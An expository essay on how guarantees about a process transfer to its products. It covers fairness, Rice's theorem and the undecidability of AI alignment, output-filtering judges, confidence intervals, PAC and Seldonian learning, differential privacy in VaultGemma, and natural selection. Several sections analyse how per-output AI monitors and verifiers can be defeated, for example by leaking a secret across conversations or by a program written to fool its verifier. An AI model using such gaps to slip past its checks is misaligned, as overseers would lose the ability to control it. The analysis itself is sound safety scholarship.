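Suppose Ann and Bea are equally qualified for a job and Ann has a new baby. An employer bids the same amount to show each of them a job advert. A pram shop bids only to reach Ann, which is reasonable because Bea has no use for a pram. If the web page has room for one advert and the pram shop outbids the employer, only Bea sees the job advert. The system then treats Ann unfairly even though neither advertiser did.

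Comparing whole groups can hide the problem as well. Suppose two tests each pass half the men and half the women, and an employer requires both. If the same men pass both tests but different women pass each one, the employer accepts half the men and no women. The separate pass rates don't show this because the result depends on how many people in each group pass both tests. Dwork and Ilvento report several cases in which group measures of fairness mislead when components are combined. They also show that components that seem unfair can make a fair system. A rule that always picks Ann and a rule that always picks Bea are both unfair, but tossing a coin to choose between the rules gives Ann and Bea an equal chance.

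Other properties combine better. The first-order facts about groups determine the first-order facts about their product. Privacy guarantees weaken when combined, but by an amount that can be calculated. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proves a similar result for chains of components built around large language models (LLMs), combining the components' separate certificates into a single limit that covers small disturbances anywhere in the chain. One certificate depends on an inequality that held for 98–100% of the long paragraphs in a test but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. The theorem is still true when the inequality fails, but it is of little use for the short queries, which seem the more likely place for an attack.

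Political philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), claims that any distribution that arises from a just one by just steps is itself just, comparing just transfers to rules of inference, which preserve truth. In his example, a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. G. A. Cohen objects that such wealth gives its owner power over other people, including some who took no part in the payments, and that the fans may not have foreseen this. Defenders reply, following Nozick, that everyone else still holds whatever they were entitled to. Voluntary payments do preserve entitlements, so this reply works if "just" means only that nobody's entitlements have been violated. But it doesn't address Cohen's concern about how much power people have over one another,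 which a million small payments can change a great deal.

### Why no program can test every other program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. We therefore can't rely on a general test for such a property instead of looking for operations that preserve it. The theorem covers only behaviour, so an algorithm can still check other properties, such as whether a program is under 100 lines long.

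Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this to AI systems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and expand the argument in a journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A program is aligned if, for every input, the judge function returns true for the program's output.

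No verifier can read a program's code and always determine correctly whether the program is aligned. For any proposed verifier, an adversary could write a program that makes it wrong. The program runs the verifier on its own code. If the answer is "aligned", the program gives an output that the judge rejects, and if the answer is "misaligned", it gives only approved outputs.

The verifier in this argument has to handle every program, including one written to defeat it. A type checker avoids the problem by rejecting some good programs, such as `if false then 0 else true`. Rice's theorem implies that, for any property of behaviour it covers, a checker that always finishes and never accepts a bad program must reject some good ones.

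### Building systems from aligned operations

Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems and build systems that are aligned by construction. They would start with a finite set of models and operations and use nothing else. The resulting systems would all be aligned if

- every starting model is aligned,
- every operation produces an aligned model when applied to aligned models, and
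- engineers build the deployed system from those models using only those operations.

This is again induction over the rules, which Rice's theorem does not rule out. It could cover infinitely many systems, but only if we can find the models and operations.

Melo and colleagues' main example concerns halting, which means finishing after a finite number of steps. Each layer of a standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always halts, whatever its weights. This guarantee covers only halting. Melo and colleagues don't offer a comparable set of operations that preserve alignment, and even feeding one model's output into another, the most obvious way to combine them, can fail to preserve it. Suppose the judge approves an edited text if it differs from the input by at most one word. Two editing programs that each change one word are aligned,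 but running one after the other can change two words.

Melo and colleagues propose a way to guarantee that the judge approves everything the system releases, for any model that halts. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge disapproves, the system releases a dummy output that the judge is known to approve. The guarantee holds even if the model is malicious. People need to trust only the checker, as with the small kernel of a proof assistant. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that running the judge takes extra time and that dummy outputs may make the system less accurate.

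The guarantee is only as good as the judge function, and nobody has one for alignment. Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main practical difficulty. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block potentially harmful outputs from language models. But those classifiers are themselves trained, so filtering with one guarantees only that the classifier approved the output, not that the output is harmless. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies the limits of such filters when their computing power is restricted, and treats them as part of how companies already deploy language models.

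Even a perfect judge of this kind would miss some failures, because it checks one input and one output at a time. It can enforce trace properties, in Clarkson and Schneider's terms, but not hyperproperties in general. If a system leaks a password by giving out one share in each of five conversations, the judge could approve every answer. Melo and colleagues let the judge see context as well, which would help within a conversation, but detecting this leak would require records from all five.

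### How a loop can undo the guarantee

The filter can check an output only if the model halts, and Melo and colleagues admit that a simple loop can destroy the guarantee that it will. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever does, so developers impose a maximum length. But an AI agent puts the model inside another loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and runs again. That outer loop may never finish, and even if it does, the judge was defined only for a single output of the model.

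Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also propose a utility function that penalises the agent for running too long, so that eventually no reward is worth continuing for. The counter stops the agent whatever its goals are, but the penalty stops it only if the agent actually maximises that utility function, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers specified is the problem that Melo and colleagues set out to solve.

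They also argue that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment becomes decidable, meaning that some algorithm could determine whether it is aligned. This is true if the inputs have a fixed size. Inputs of $L$ bits give $2^L$ cases, and a computer could in principle run the system and the judge on all of them. This is impractical even for 300-bit inputs, which give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe.

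If the input can be any size, knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its alignment decidable. For any program M, we can write a new program that, given a number $n$, runs M for $n$ steps, then gives a forbidden output if M has finished and an approved one otherwise. The new program halts on every input, and it is aligned exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any always-halting program is aligned would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Melo and colleagues also note that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

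### What undecidability leaves open

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting attention to finite, halting machines doesn't solve the problem. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may be hopelessly long, as with chess, which is finite but has roughly $10^{44}$ positions. He then invokes Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. A system that rewrites itself may turn into any of a huge range of finite systems, so he argues that certifying its present form is not enough.

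Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a good objection to relying on exhaustive search, but it doesn't refute construction from aligned operations. It rules out an algorithm that decides, for every first-order sentence, whether that sentence is true in all finite structures. Mathematicians still routinely prove particular sentences about all finite structures, such as that every finite, non-empty list of different numbers has a largest member. Similarly, Milner's theorem establishes that none of the infinitely many well-typed programs will go wrong, even though no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

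Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification, which he represents as a fixed procedure that takes a program and returns its successor. He shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a program and its successor have the same safety status, either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem applies only if the procedure turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it doesn't apply when every permitted change preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this for a system limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, although he expects such a system to lose some of its capacity to improve itself.

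He draws a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. He claims that under the same conditions, even if we know that a program is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. One of his examples contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the self-modification produces a successor that gives no answer for any input except possibly 0. The successor is always unsafe, so an algorithm that always prints "unsafe" is correct. In this example, no algorithm can determine whether the original program was safe, which he assumes we know.

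Rice's theorem and related results therefore don't rule out what Melo and colleagues want. A class of systems can be restricted enough for one proof to cover all of it, but the class then excludes some systems that would have been acceptable. Neither paper identifies operations that provably preserve alignment and are powerful enough to build a useful AI system.

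## Guarantees about averages and probabilities

A proof by induction covers every product of a process. For most processes nobody has such a proof, so people settle for knowing how often the process gives a good result, or what its results are like on average. These claims can be just as rigorous, but they describe the results as a whole, so working out what they imply about a single product takes some care.

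### The interval between two draws

Suppose a machine produces random numbers spread evenly over a range of width 1, and we want to find the centre of the range. We take two independent draws and report the interval between them. Each draw is equally likely to fall above or below the centre. Both fall below it a quarter of the time, and both fall above it another quarter. The other half of the time they fall on opposite sides, so the interval contains the centre.

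Statisticians call this rule a 50% confidence procedure, because over repeated samples 50% of its intervals contain the true value, whatever that value is. They call each interval it produces a 50% confidence interval.

Suppose the draws are 3.1 and 3.8. Every draw lies within 0.5 of the centre, so two draws on the same side of it can't be more than 0.5 apart. These two are 0.7 apart, so they lie on opposite sides, and the interval between them certainly contains the centre. If the draws are 3.10 and 3.11, the chance that the interval contains the centre is only about 1%.

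The 1% comes from a formula for the chance that the centre lies between the two draws, which is $d/(1-d)$ when the distance $d$ between them is at most 0.5. The lower draw is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of length $1-d$, since the upper draw must also fit inside the range. The centre lies between the draws when the lower draw falls in the stretch of length $d$ just below the centre.

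| Distance between the draws | Chance that the interval contains the centre |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| more than 0.5 | 100% |

The 50% figure is still correct for the procedure. A quarter of all pairs are more than 0.5 apart, and their intervals always contain the centre. One third of the remaining pairs also have intervals that contain it, which adds another quarter of all pairs.

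*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a lost submersible that is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line. If the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the interval between them looks precise, but it has only about a 5% chance of containing the hatch. Yet this procedure ranks best under the standard theory once the impossible values are trimmed from its widest intervals, because it includes wrong locations less often than its rivals do.

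A better method uses the distance $d$ between the draws. The centre must lie within 0.5 of both draws, so it lies in a range of length $1-d$ around their midpoint. We can report the middle half of that range, which contains the centre half the time at every distance. This interval is 0.495 wide when the draws are 0.01 apart and 0.05 wide when they are 0.9 apart, so its width now indicates how precisely the draws locate the centre.

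Morey and colleagues call it the "fundamental confidence fallacy" to treat the procedure's 50% as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. They point out that Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory in the 1930s, explicitly rejected that reading. He recommended confidence intervals because a person who always acts on them will be right with the stated frequency. Neyman avoided the fallacy by refusing to give individual intervals any probability. Another way to avoid it is to take account of everything the data reveal, which is more useful to rescuers who can drop only one line.

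Inspecting a product can overturn a conclusion drawn from its process, even if the claim about the process is true. For example, the fact that a factory sterilises 99% of its vials is no reason to trust one with a cracked seal.

### An average that no member matches

An average can have a property that none of the things averaged has. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the order of its inputs shouldn't matter, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) should give the same output. The network is trained on one example, in which (1, 1) should give 2. If the weights start at 0 and 1, gradient descent raises both equally until they reach 0.5 and 1.5. If they start at 1 and 0, they end at 1.5 and 0.5.

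For the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5. For (0, 1), these outputs are swapped. Both networks violate the symmetry, but their average output is 1 for either input. This happens because the training example is unchanged when its inputs are swapped. If every starting point is as likely as its swapped version, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1), each training run has an equally likely mirror image, and the asymmetries cancel in the average.

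Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, prove a result of this kind for a broad range of deep networks. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, whose outputs the user averages. A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way, so that, for example, rotating a medical image rotates the outline of the tumour by the same angle. Their theorem makes the average exactly equivariant at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, provided that

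- the networks are infinitely wide,
- the average runs over all possible starting weights, and
- the training data include every transformed copy of every example.

No real ensemble meets these conditions. Engineers train a few networks of finite width, and they can't include every rotation of an image when there are infinitely many angles. Gerken and Kessel derived bounds on the resulting errors. In experiments on simulated magnets, pictures of clothing and slides of human tissue, they found that even small ensembles nearly satisfied the symmetry.

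If a hospital deploys the whole ensemble, the ensemble is the product and it has the symmetry, at least approximately. If the hospital deploys a single member to save on computing, the theorem provides no assurance about that network. (Engineers can also build a symmetry into the architecture, so that every network has it.)

### Probably approximately correct

The standard guarantee in machine learning theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Under this guarantee, the learning algorithm has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of returning a model whose error rate on new cases is at most $\epsilon$. Training data can happen to be unrepresentative and lead to a model with a higher error rate, but the probability of this is at most $\delta$.

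Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate rules for spotting spam, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that sorts 200 sample emails correctly. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than 5% of emails. The chance that a particular bad rule gets all 200 right is less than $0.95^{200}$, which is about 0.000035. There are fewer than 1,000 bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all 200 right is at most about 3.5%. So with a probability of about 96.5% or more, the engineer picks a rule that is wrong about at most 5% of emails.

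The chosen rule is either bad or not. The 96.5% applies to the whole procedure of drawing 200 emails and picking a rule, just as the 50% applied to drawing two numbers and reporting the interval.

The calculation depends on the number of candidates, which is impractically large for neural networks. A network with a billion 32-bit weights is one of $2^{32{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, so the same argument would need more than 400 billion examples. There are more refined versions of the argument, but a simple solution is to train a network first and then test it on fresh data. The test then involves only one candidate, however many the training could have produced.

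### An algorithm that may return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build such a test into the learning algorithm. They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerable probability of failure $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm $a$ returns when trained on data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

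$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Only the data are random here. In their main design, the algorithm

1. splits the data into two parts,
2. uses the first part to choose one candidate model that should perform well and pass the test,
3. uses the second part to compute an upper limit on the candidate's undesirable behaviour, by a method that is right with probability at least $1-\delta$, and
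4. returns the candidate if the limit is acceptable, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a user will accept a model that does harm in at most 5% of cases, and sets $\delta$ to 0.05. The candidate does harm in 2% of 1,000 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$ for $m$ test cases. Here the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper limit is 5.9% and the algorithm returns nothing. If the rate were still 2% after 2,000 cases, the upper limit would be 4.7% and the algorithm would return the model.

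The two parts of the data must be separate. Thomas and colleagues show that if an algorithm instead checks every possible model on the same data and chooses among those that pass, its chance of choosing an unsafe one can be as high as $\delta$ times the number of models, capped at 1.

One test of the Seldonian approach used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were on average too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95% probability. The probability is approximate because these versions used Student's t-test, which needs less data than Hoeffding's inequality but relies on an assumption that is only roughly true. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, a standard algorithm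 often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with one to five months of data.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is trivially Seldonian. The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe model, but it does not ensure that 95% of the returned models are safe. Suppose every candidate is unsafe and the safety test wrongly passes 5% of them. The algorithm then returns an unsafe model in 5% of runs and no model in the rest, which satisfies the constraint even though every model it returns is unsafe. Developers should therefore record how often the test rejects candidates, and be suspicious of a model that passed after a long run of rejections.

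Conformal methods, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts with Seldonian algorithms, guarantee only that the expected loss stays below a chosen level. A method could meet an average limit of 1% by doing no harm in 99 deployments out of 100 and causing harm at every opportunity in the other one. But the conformal method in that paper can make someone else's unsafe model acceptable by rejecting some of its proposed actions, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify or withhold its own model.

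### When deployment differs from the test

These calculations assume that the test cases are drawn independently from the same population as the cases the model will be used on. If spammers change their wording next month, the 96.5% no longer applies to the messages the model receives. Thomas and colleagues left open whether their guarantees could be extended to future data that differ slightly from the training data.

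This is a practical problem. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) takes a classifier that predicts income from 2014 US state data and applies it unchanged to 2018 data. The classifier's accuracy could fall and its violations of a fairness measure could grow.

Developers can keep a guarantee when the population changes if they know enough about the change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes an extension of the Seldonian safety test to populations whose group proportions change. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% for group A and 10% for group B. If B makes up a tenth of the test data, the overall rate is 2.8%, which is within a limit of 5%. If B makes up half of the population in deployment, the rate is 6%. A developer who knows that B's share will stay between 10% and 30% can test against the worst case,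 which is 4.4%, and still release the model. The extended algorithm runs this test with upper bounds on the error rates, because the true rates are unknown, and returns no model if the worst case exceeds the limit.

The new guarantee depends on the proportions staying within the stated range and on nothing else changing. If people in group B start to behave differently, it fails too. *Conformal Policy Control* mentions another extension that uses statistical forecasts of how conditions will change, so part of its guarantee depends on how accurate the forecast is.

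### Twenty releases

A failure probability that is acceptable for one run may be too high over many runs. Suppose a company releases twenty models, each from an independent run with a 5% chance of producing an unsafe model. The chance that all twenty are safe is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 64%.

If the runs aren't independent, the company can still add up the failure probabilities. Thomas and colleagues note that the chance of at least one failure in $k$ runs is at most $k\delta$ (or 1, if $k\delta$ is larger). To keep that chance to at most 5% over twenty releases, the company needs a $\delta$ of 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If the runs are independent, the same $\delta$ gives a 4.9% chance of at least one failure.

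The stricter standard lowers $\delta$ from $1/20$ to $1/400$, but the company needs only twice as many test cases per release to keep the same margin. In Hoeffding's inequality, the number of cases needed for a given margin is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, and $\ln 400$ is exactly twice $\ln 20$.

A company that doesn't know how many releases it will make can't divide its allowed failure probability equally among them. If it uses the same $\delta$ above zero for every release, independent runs that each fail with that probability will eventually produce a failure. The company can instead allow a 2.5% chance of failure for the first release, 1.25% for the second and so on, halving each time, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that modifies itself repeatedly. Each release also needs fresh test data, or a method that accounts for reusing old data.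 A developer who adjusts an unsafe model and retests it on the same cases until it passes on the twentieth try has made twenty attempts, even if only one model is released.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can affect the output of a random procedure.

An older survey technique has this property. A researcher who wants to know how many people evade tax asks each respondent to toss a coin in private. Respondents answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tax evader then answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from an evader, but it doesn't prove that the respondent evades tax. The researcher can still estimate how many people do, since 30% of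 a large group answering "yes" suggests that about 10% are evaders.

In general, two data sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A random procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring data sets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In the survey, $\delta$ is 0 and $e^\epsilon$ is 3, so $\epsilon$ is about 1.1. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. A positive $\delta$ allows rare outputs that reveal more, so $\delta$ should be tiny.

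The definition compares the probabilities of outputs, so it can apply only to the procedure. A "yes" on a form looks the same whether it came from a coin flip or a truthful answer, and identical network weights can likewise come from different procedures. A procedure that ignores its data and always outputs the same weights is perfectly private. Another might output those same weights only if Ann's medical record is in the data, so anyone who knows the procedure can tell from the weights that her record is there. Examining the weights cannot show which procedure produced them.

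Looking at the output invalidated the 50% for confidence intervals, but it can't invalidate this guarantee. When $\delta$ is 0, the limit applies to each possible output separately, so no output can change an observer's odds that a record was in the data by more than a factor of $e^\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 2, that factor is 7.4. An observer who initially put the probability at 1% could then raise it to at most 7%, and one who started at 50% could raise it to at most 88%.

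### Reusing and combining private outputs

Compressing a differentially private model, querying it or fine-tuning it on new data doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for the original records, as long as nobody uses those records again. This property, called post-processing, holds because the definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, including the set of all weights that would lead to a given final result. The guarantee doesn't cover new data used for fine-tuning.

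When several outputs are based on the same records, their $\epsilon$ values add up, and so do their $\delta$ values. If $e^\epsilon$ is 3 and the researcher puts the tax question to the same person twice, with fresh coins each time, two "yes" answers are $e^{2\epsilon}$, or nine, times as likely from an evader as from a non-evader. After ten rounds, ten "yes" answers would be 59,049 times as likely, and the coins would offer little protection. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds on the total for long series of steps, which make private training practical.

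An older standard, k-anonymity, is a property of the product. A published table is k-anonymous if everyone in it shares their identifying details, such as age band and district, with at least $k-1$ others. Anyone can check this by looking at the table. But suppose two hospitals each publish a 4-anonymous table, and a neighbour knows that Ann attended both for the same illness. The four patients in the first table who match her details have flu, asthma, diabetes and gout. The four in the second have diabetes, migraine, anaemia and a broken wrist. Only diabetes appears in both groups, so the two tables together reveal Ann's diagnosis. A single table can also reveal a diagnosis if all four matching patients have the same illness.

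### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At its release, it was the largest such model with openly available weights. Developers more commonly apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger pretraining data unprotected.

At each training step, the computer calculates separately how each example would change the weights. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, sums the changes and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. One example can therefore have only a limited effect, which the noise helps to hide. Google ran 100,000 steps with about 518,000 examples in each. Large batches help because the same amount of noise distorts a sum of many changes less.

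For the whole of training, $\epsilon$ is at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. This guarantee applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to a person or a document. A long document may fill several sequences, and some documents may have entered the data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For seven identical sequences, the general bound weakens to an $\epsilon$ of 14, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of over a million. That is an upper limit, and real leakage may be far smaller, but someone whose address appears on many web pages can't rely on an $\epsilon$ of 2.

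Although $\delta$ is small for a single sequence, the data set's 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, and 13 billion times $\delta$ is about 1.4. The definition alone would therefore permit a procedure that published one or two training sequences in full, although adding noise at every step does not do this.

The privacy has a cost in accuracy. *VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights:

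| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in factual accuracy. On science topics, the privately trained VaultGemma averaged 39.5% for factuality, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the data and much of the recipe of the older Gemma 2.

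Google also tested the finished model on about a million samples of training text, giving it 50 tokens from each and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model sometimes did. This test could not have established the guarantee, which also covers the billions of sequences that nobody tried, but it could have exposed a mistake in the code or the accounting. Suppose a long random password occurs in just one training sequence. A model trained without that sequence has practically no chance of producing the password, so the guarantee means that training has at most about a one in nine billion chance of yielding a model that readily produces it. If VaultGemma had reproduced several such passwords, the most likely explanation would have been that Google had not run the procedure it described.

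## Natural selection and the organisms it produces

Natural selection happens when organisms differ in traits that their offspring inherit, and the traits that lead to more offspring become more common. Over many generations this has produced eyes, wings and immune systems. These results don't imply, as people tend to assume, that every organism is good at reproducing, or even that humans must deep down want to spread their genes.

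### What is true of every organism

Every ancestor of every organism reproduced. The proof is by induction, like the one for the MU puzzle. The first living things had no ancestors, so the claim is trivially true of them. The ancestors of any later organism are its parents, who reproduced when they produced it, and the parents' own ancestors, who by the induction hypothesis also reproduced.

Every organism descends only from organisms that reproduced. This would be true even if a lottery decided which ones reproduced, so it doesn't depend on selection. Selection makes an organism more likely than it would be under a lottery to have traits that helped its ancestors leave offspring.

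The guarantee also covers only an organism's ancestors. Reproducing is not an inductive invariant, because every parent reproduces but many of their offspring don't. A cod can lay several million eggs in a season, but in a stable population only about two of the eggs she lays in her lifetime become breeding adults.

Even an organism that can't reproduce comes from ancestors that all did. In several kinds of ant, the workers have no ovaries, but their mother, the queen, reproduced, and so did all her ancestors. Selection can explain the workers' sterility because a gene can spread either through the offspring of the animal that carries it (direct fitness) or through relatives that the animal helps and that carry the same gene (indirect fitness). Inclusive fitness is the sum of the two. A worker has no direct fitness, but she helps her mother raise brothers and sisters, some of which become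 the next queens and males.

Mules are almost always sterile, but selection didn't favour this. A horse has 64 chromosomes and a donkey has 62, so a mule has 63, which don't pair up properly when its eggs or sperm form. All of a mule's ancestors still reproduced, as did those of every horse and donkey. The same is true of an oak tree, which has no desires.

### The best population still has badly adapted members

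Perhaps selection guarantees something about the population instead. The sickle-cell gene is a good test because, in a simple model, selection raises the population's average fitness to the highest level it can reach.

Everyone inherits one copy of the gene from each parent, and each copy is either the common version, A, or the sickle version, S. People with one of each have some protection from malaria. People with two copies of S have sickle-cell disease, which is often fatal without treatment. The fitnesses below are illustrative values for a region with malaria, scaled so that the highest is 1. The last column gives each combination's share of births once selection no longer changes the frequencies, assuming people choose partners without regard to this gene.

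| Genes | Effect | Fitness | Share of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | no protection from malaria | 0.9 | 79.0% |
| AS | some protection from malaria | 1 | 19.8% |
| SS | sickle-cell disease | 0.2 | 1.2% |

Let $q$ be the fraction of all copies that are S. A copy of S is paired with an A with probability $1-q$ and with another S with probability $q$, so its average fitness is $(1-q) + 0.2q$, or $1 - 0.8q$. The average fitness of a copy of A is $0.9 + 0.1q$. When S is rare, it is nearly always paired with A, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, it is paired with another S more often and its average fitness falls. The fraction $q$ settles at 1/9, where the two averages are equal.

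The mean fitness of the population is

$$0.9(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q) + 0.2q^2 = 0.9 + 0.2q - 0.9q^2,$$

which is also highest at $q = 1/9$, where it is about 0.911. Selection has made the population as fit as this model allows. Yet in every generation 79% of babies have no protection from malaria, and about one in 81 has sickle-cell disease. No individual has a fitness of 0.911.

The population would do better if everyone were AS, but it couldn't stay that way. A quarter of the children of AS couples are AA and a quarter are SS, so the next generation would have a mean fitness of only 0.775, compared with 0.9 in a population with no S. The fittest parents can't pass on the combination that makes them fit, because each parent passes on only one of its two copies of the gene.

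### Does selection produce maximisers?

In 1930, Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. Under the theorem, the rate at which fitness increases equals the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much inherited differences affect fitness. A variance is never negative, so many biologists took the theorem to mean that mean fitness can never fall.

Mean fitness can fall even when selection is the only thing changing the population. Kaj Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* gives an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. In a population of fruit bushes, some plants evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. These trees spread because they get more light and water, although a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and spend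 energy on trunks, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Suppose, for example, that when a fraction $p$ of the plants are trees, each bush leaves $3 - 2p$ offspring and each tree leaves $4 - 2p$. A tree always leaves one more offspring than a bush, so trees take over. The mean number of offspring per plant is $3 - p$, so it falls from 3 to 2 as trees replace bushes.

George Price argued in 1972 that Fisher's theorem was correct but narrower than most readers had thought. On his reading, it gives only the part of the change in fitness that comes directly from selection changing the frequencies of genes, with the effects of each gene held fixed. For example, in a population of half bushes and half trees, each bush leaves 2 offspring and each tree leaves 3, so the mean is 2.5. In the next generation, trees make up 60% of the plants. If bushes still left 2 offspring and trees 3, the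 mean would rise to 2.6. This increase of 0.1 is the part Fisher's theorem covers, and it equals the variance in fitness, 0.25, divided by the original mean, 2.5. But the extra trees cast more shade, so bushes now leave 1.8 offspring and trees 2.8, and the mean falls to 2.4.

Even if mean fitness always rose, that would be a fact about populations. Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to connect selection in populations to the behaviour of individuals. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, summarises it as a proof that selection leads organisms to act as if they were solving the problem of maximising their own fitness. Grafen defines such a problem, in which each individual has a set of possible actions, and proves several links between its solution and gene frequencies. One link is that if every individual acts optimally, selection isn't expected to change any gene's frequency.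 Another is that if no gene's frequency is expected to change, and no possible alternative would spread if it appeared, then every individual acts optimally.

The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (2014), object that these links don't justify assuming, as biologists want to, that selection will produce adaptive behaviour, because the links hold even when genetic constraints prevent this. In the sickle-cell population, for example, gene frequencies are stable, but most members are less fit than an AS person because inheritance keeps producing the other two combinations. So a proof that gene frequencies stay constant when individuals are optimal doesn't let us infer optimality from constant frequencies.

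This seems right to me as a point about what the proofs establish. Biologists who study animal behaviour still have good reason to ask what a fitness-maximising animal would do, because the answer often predicts what real animals do. But a correct prediction about one behaviour in one species is evidence about that case, and biologists have to check each new case.

### Executing adaptations

An animal can also behave as if it were maximising fitness without representing fitness. Squirrels bury nuts and so have food in winter, but hand-reared squirrels make the same burying motions on a bare floor, where there is no soil to cover the nut. These motions are better explained as an inherited routine that worked where squirrels evolved than as a plan for getting through the winter.

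John Tooby and Leda Cosmides applied this idea to the human mind in works such as *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They held that selection gives organisms particular adaptations, such as tastes, fears and attachments, and that organisms act on these whether or not doing so increases their fitness in present conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the distinction in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago these were scarce and valuable, and people who liked them left more descendants. People today have the same taste buds but can buy ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than any food their ancestors ate. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a biscuit unless they were starving.

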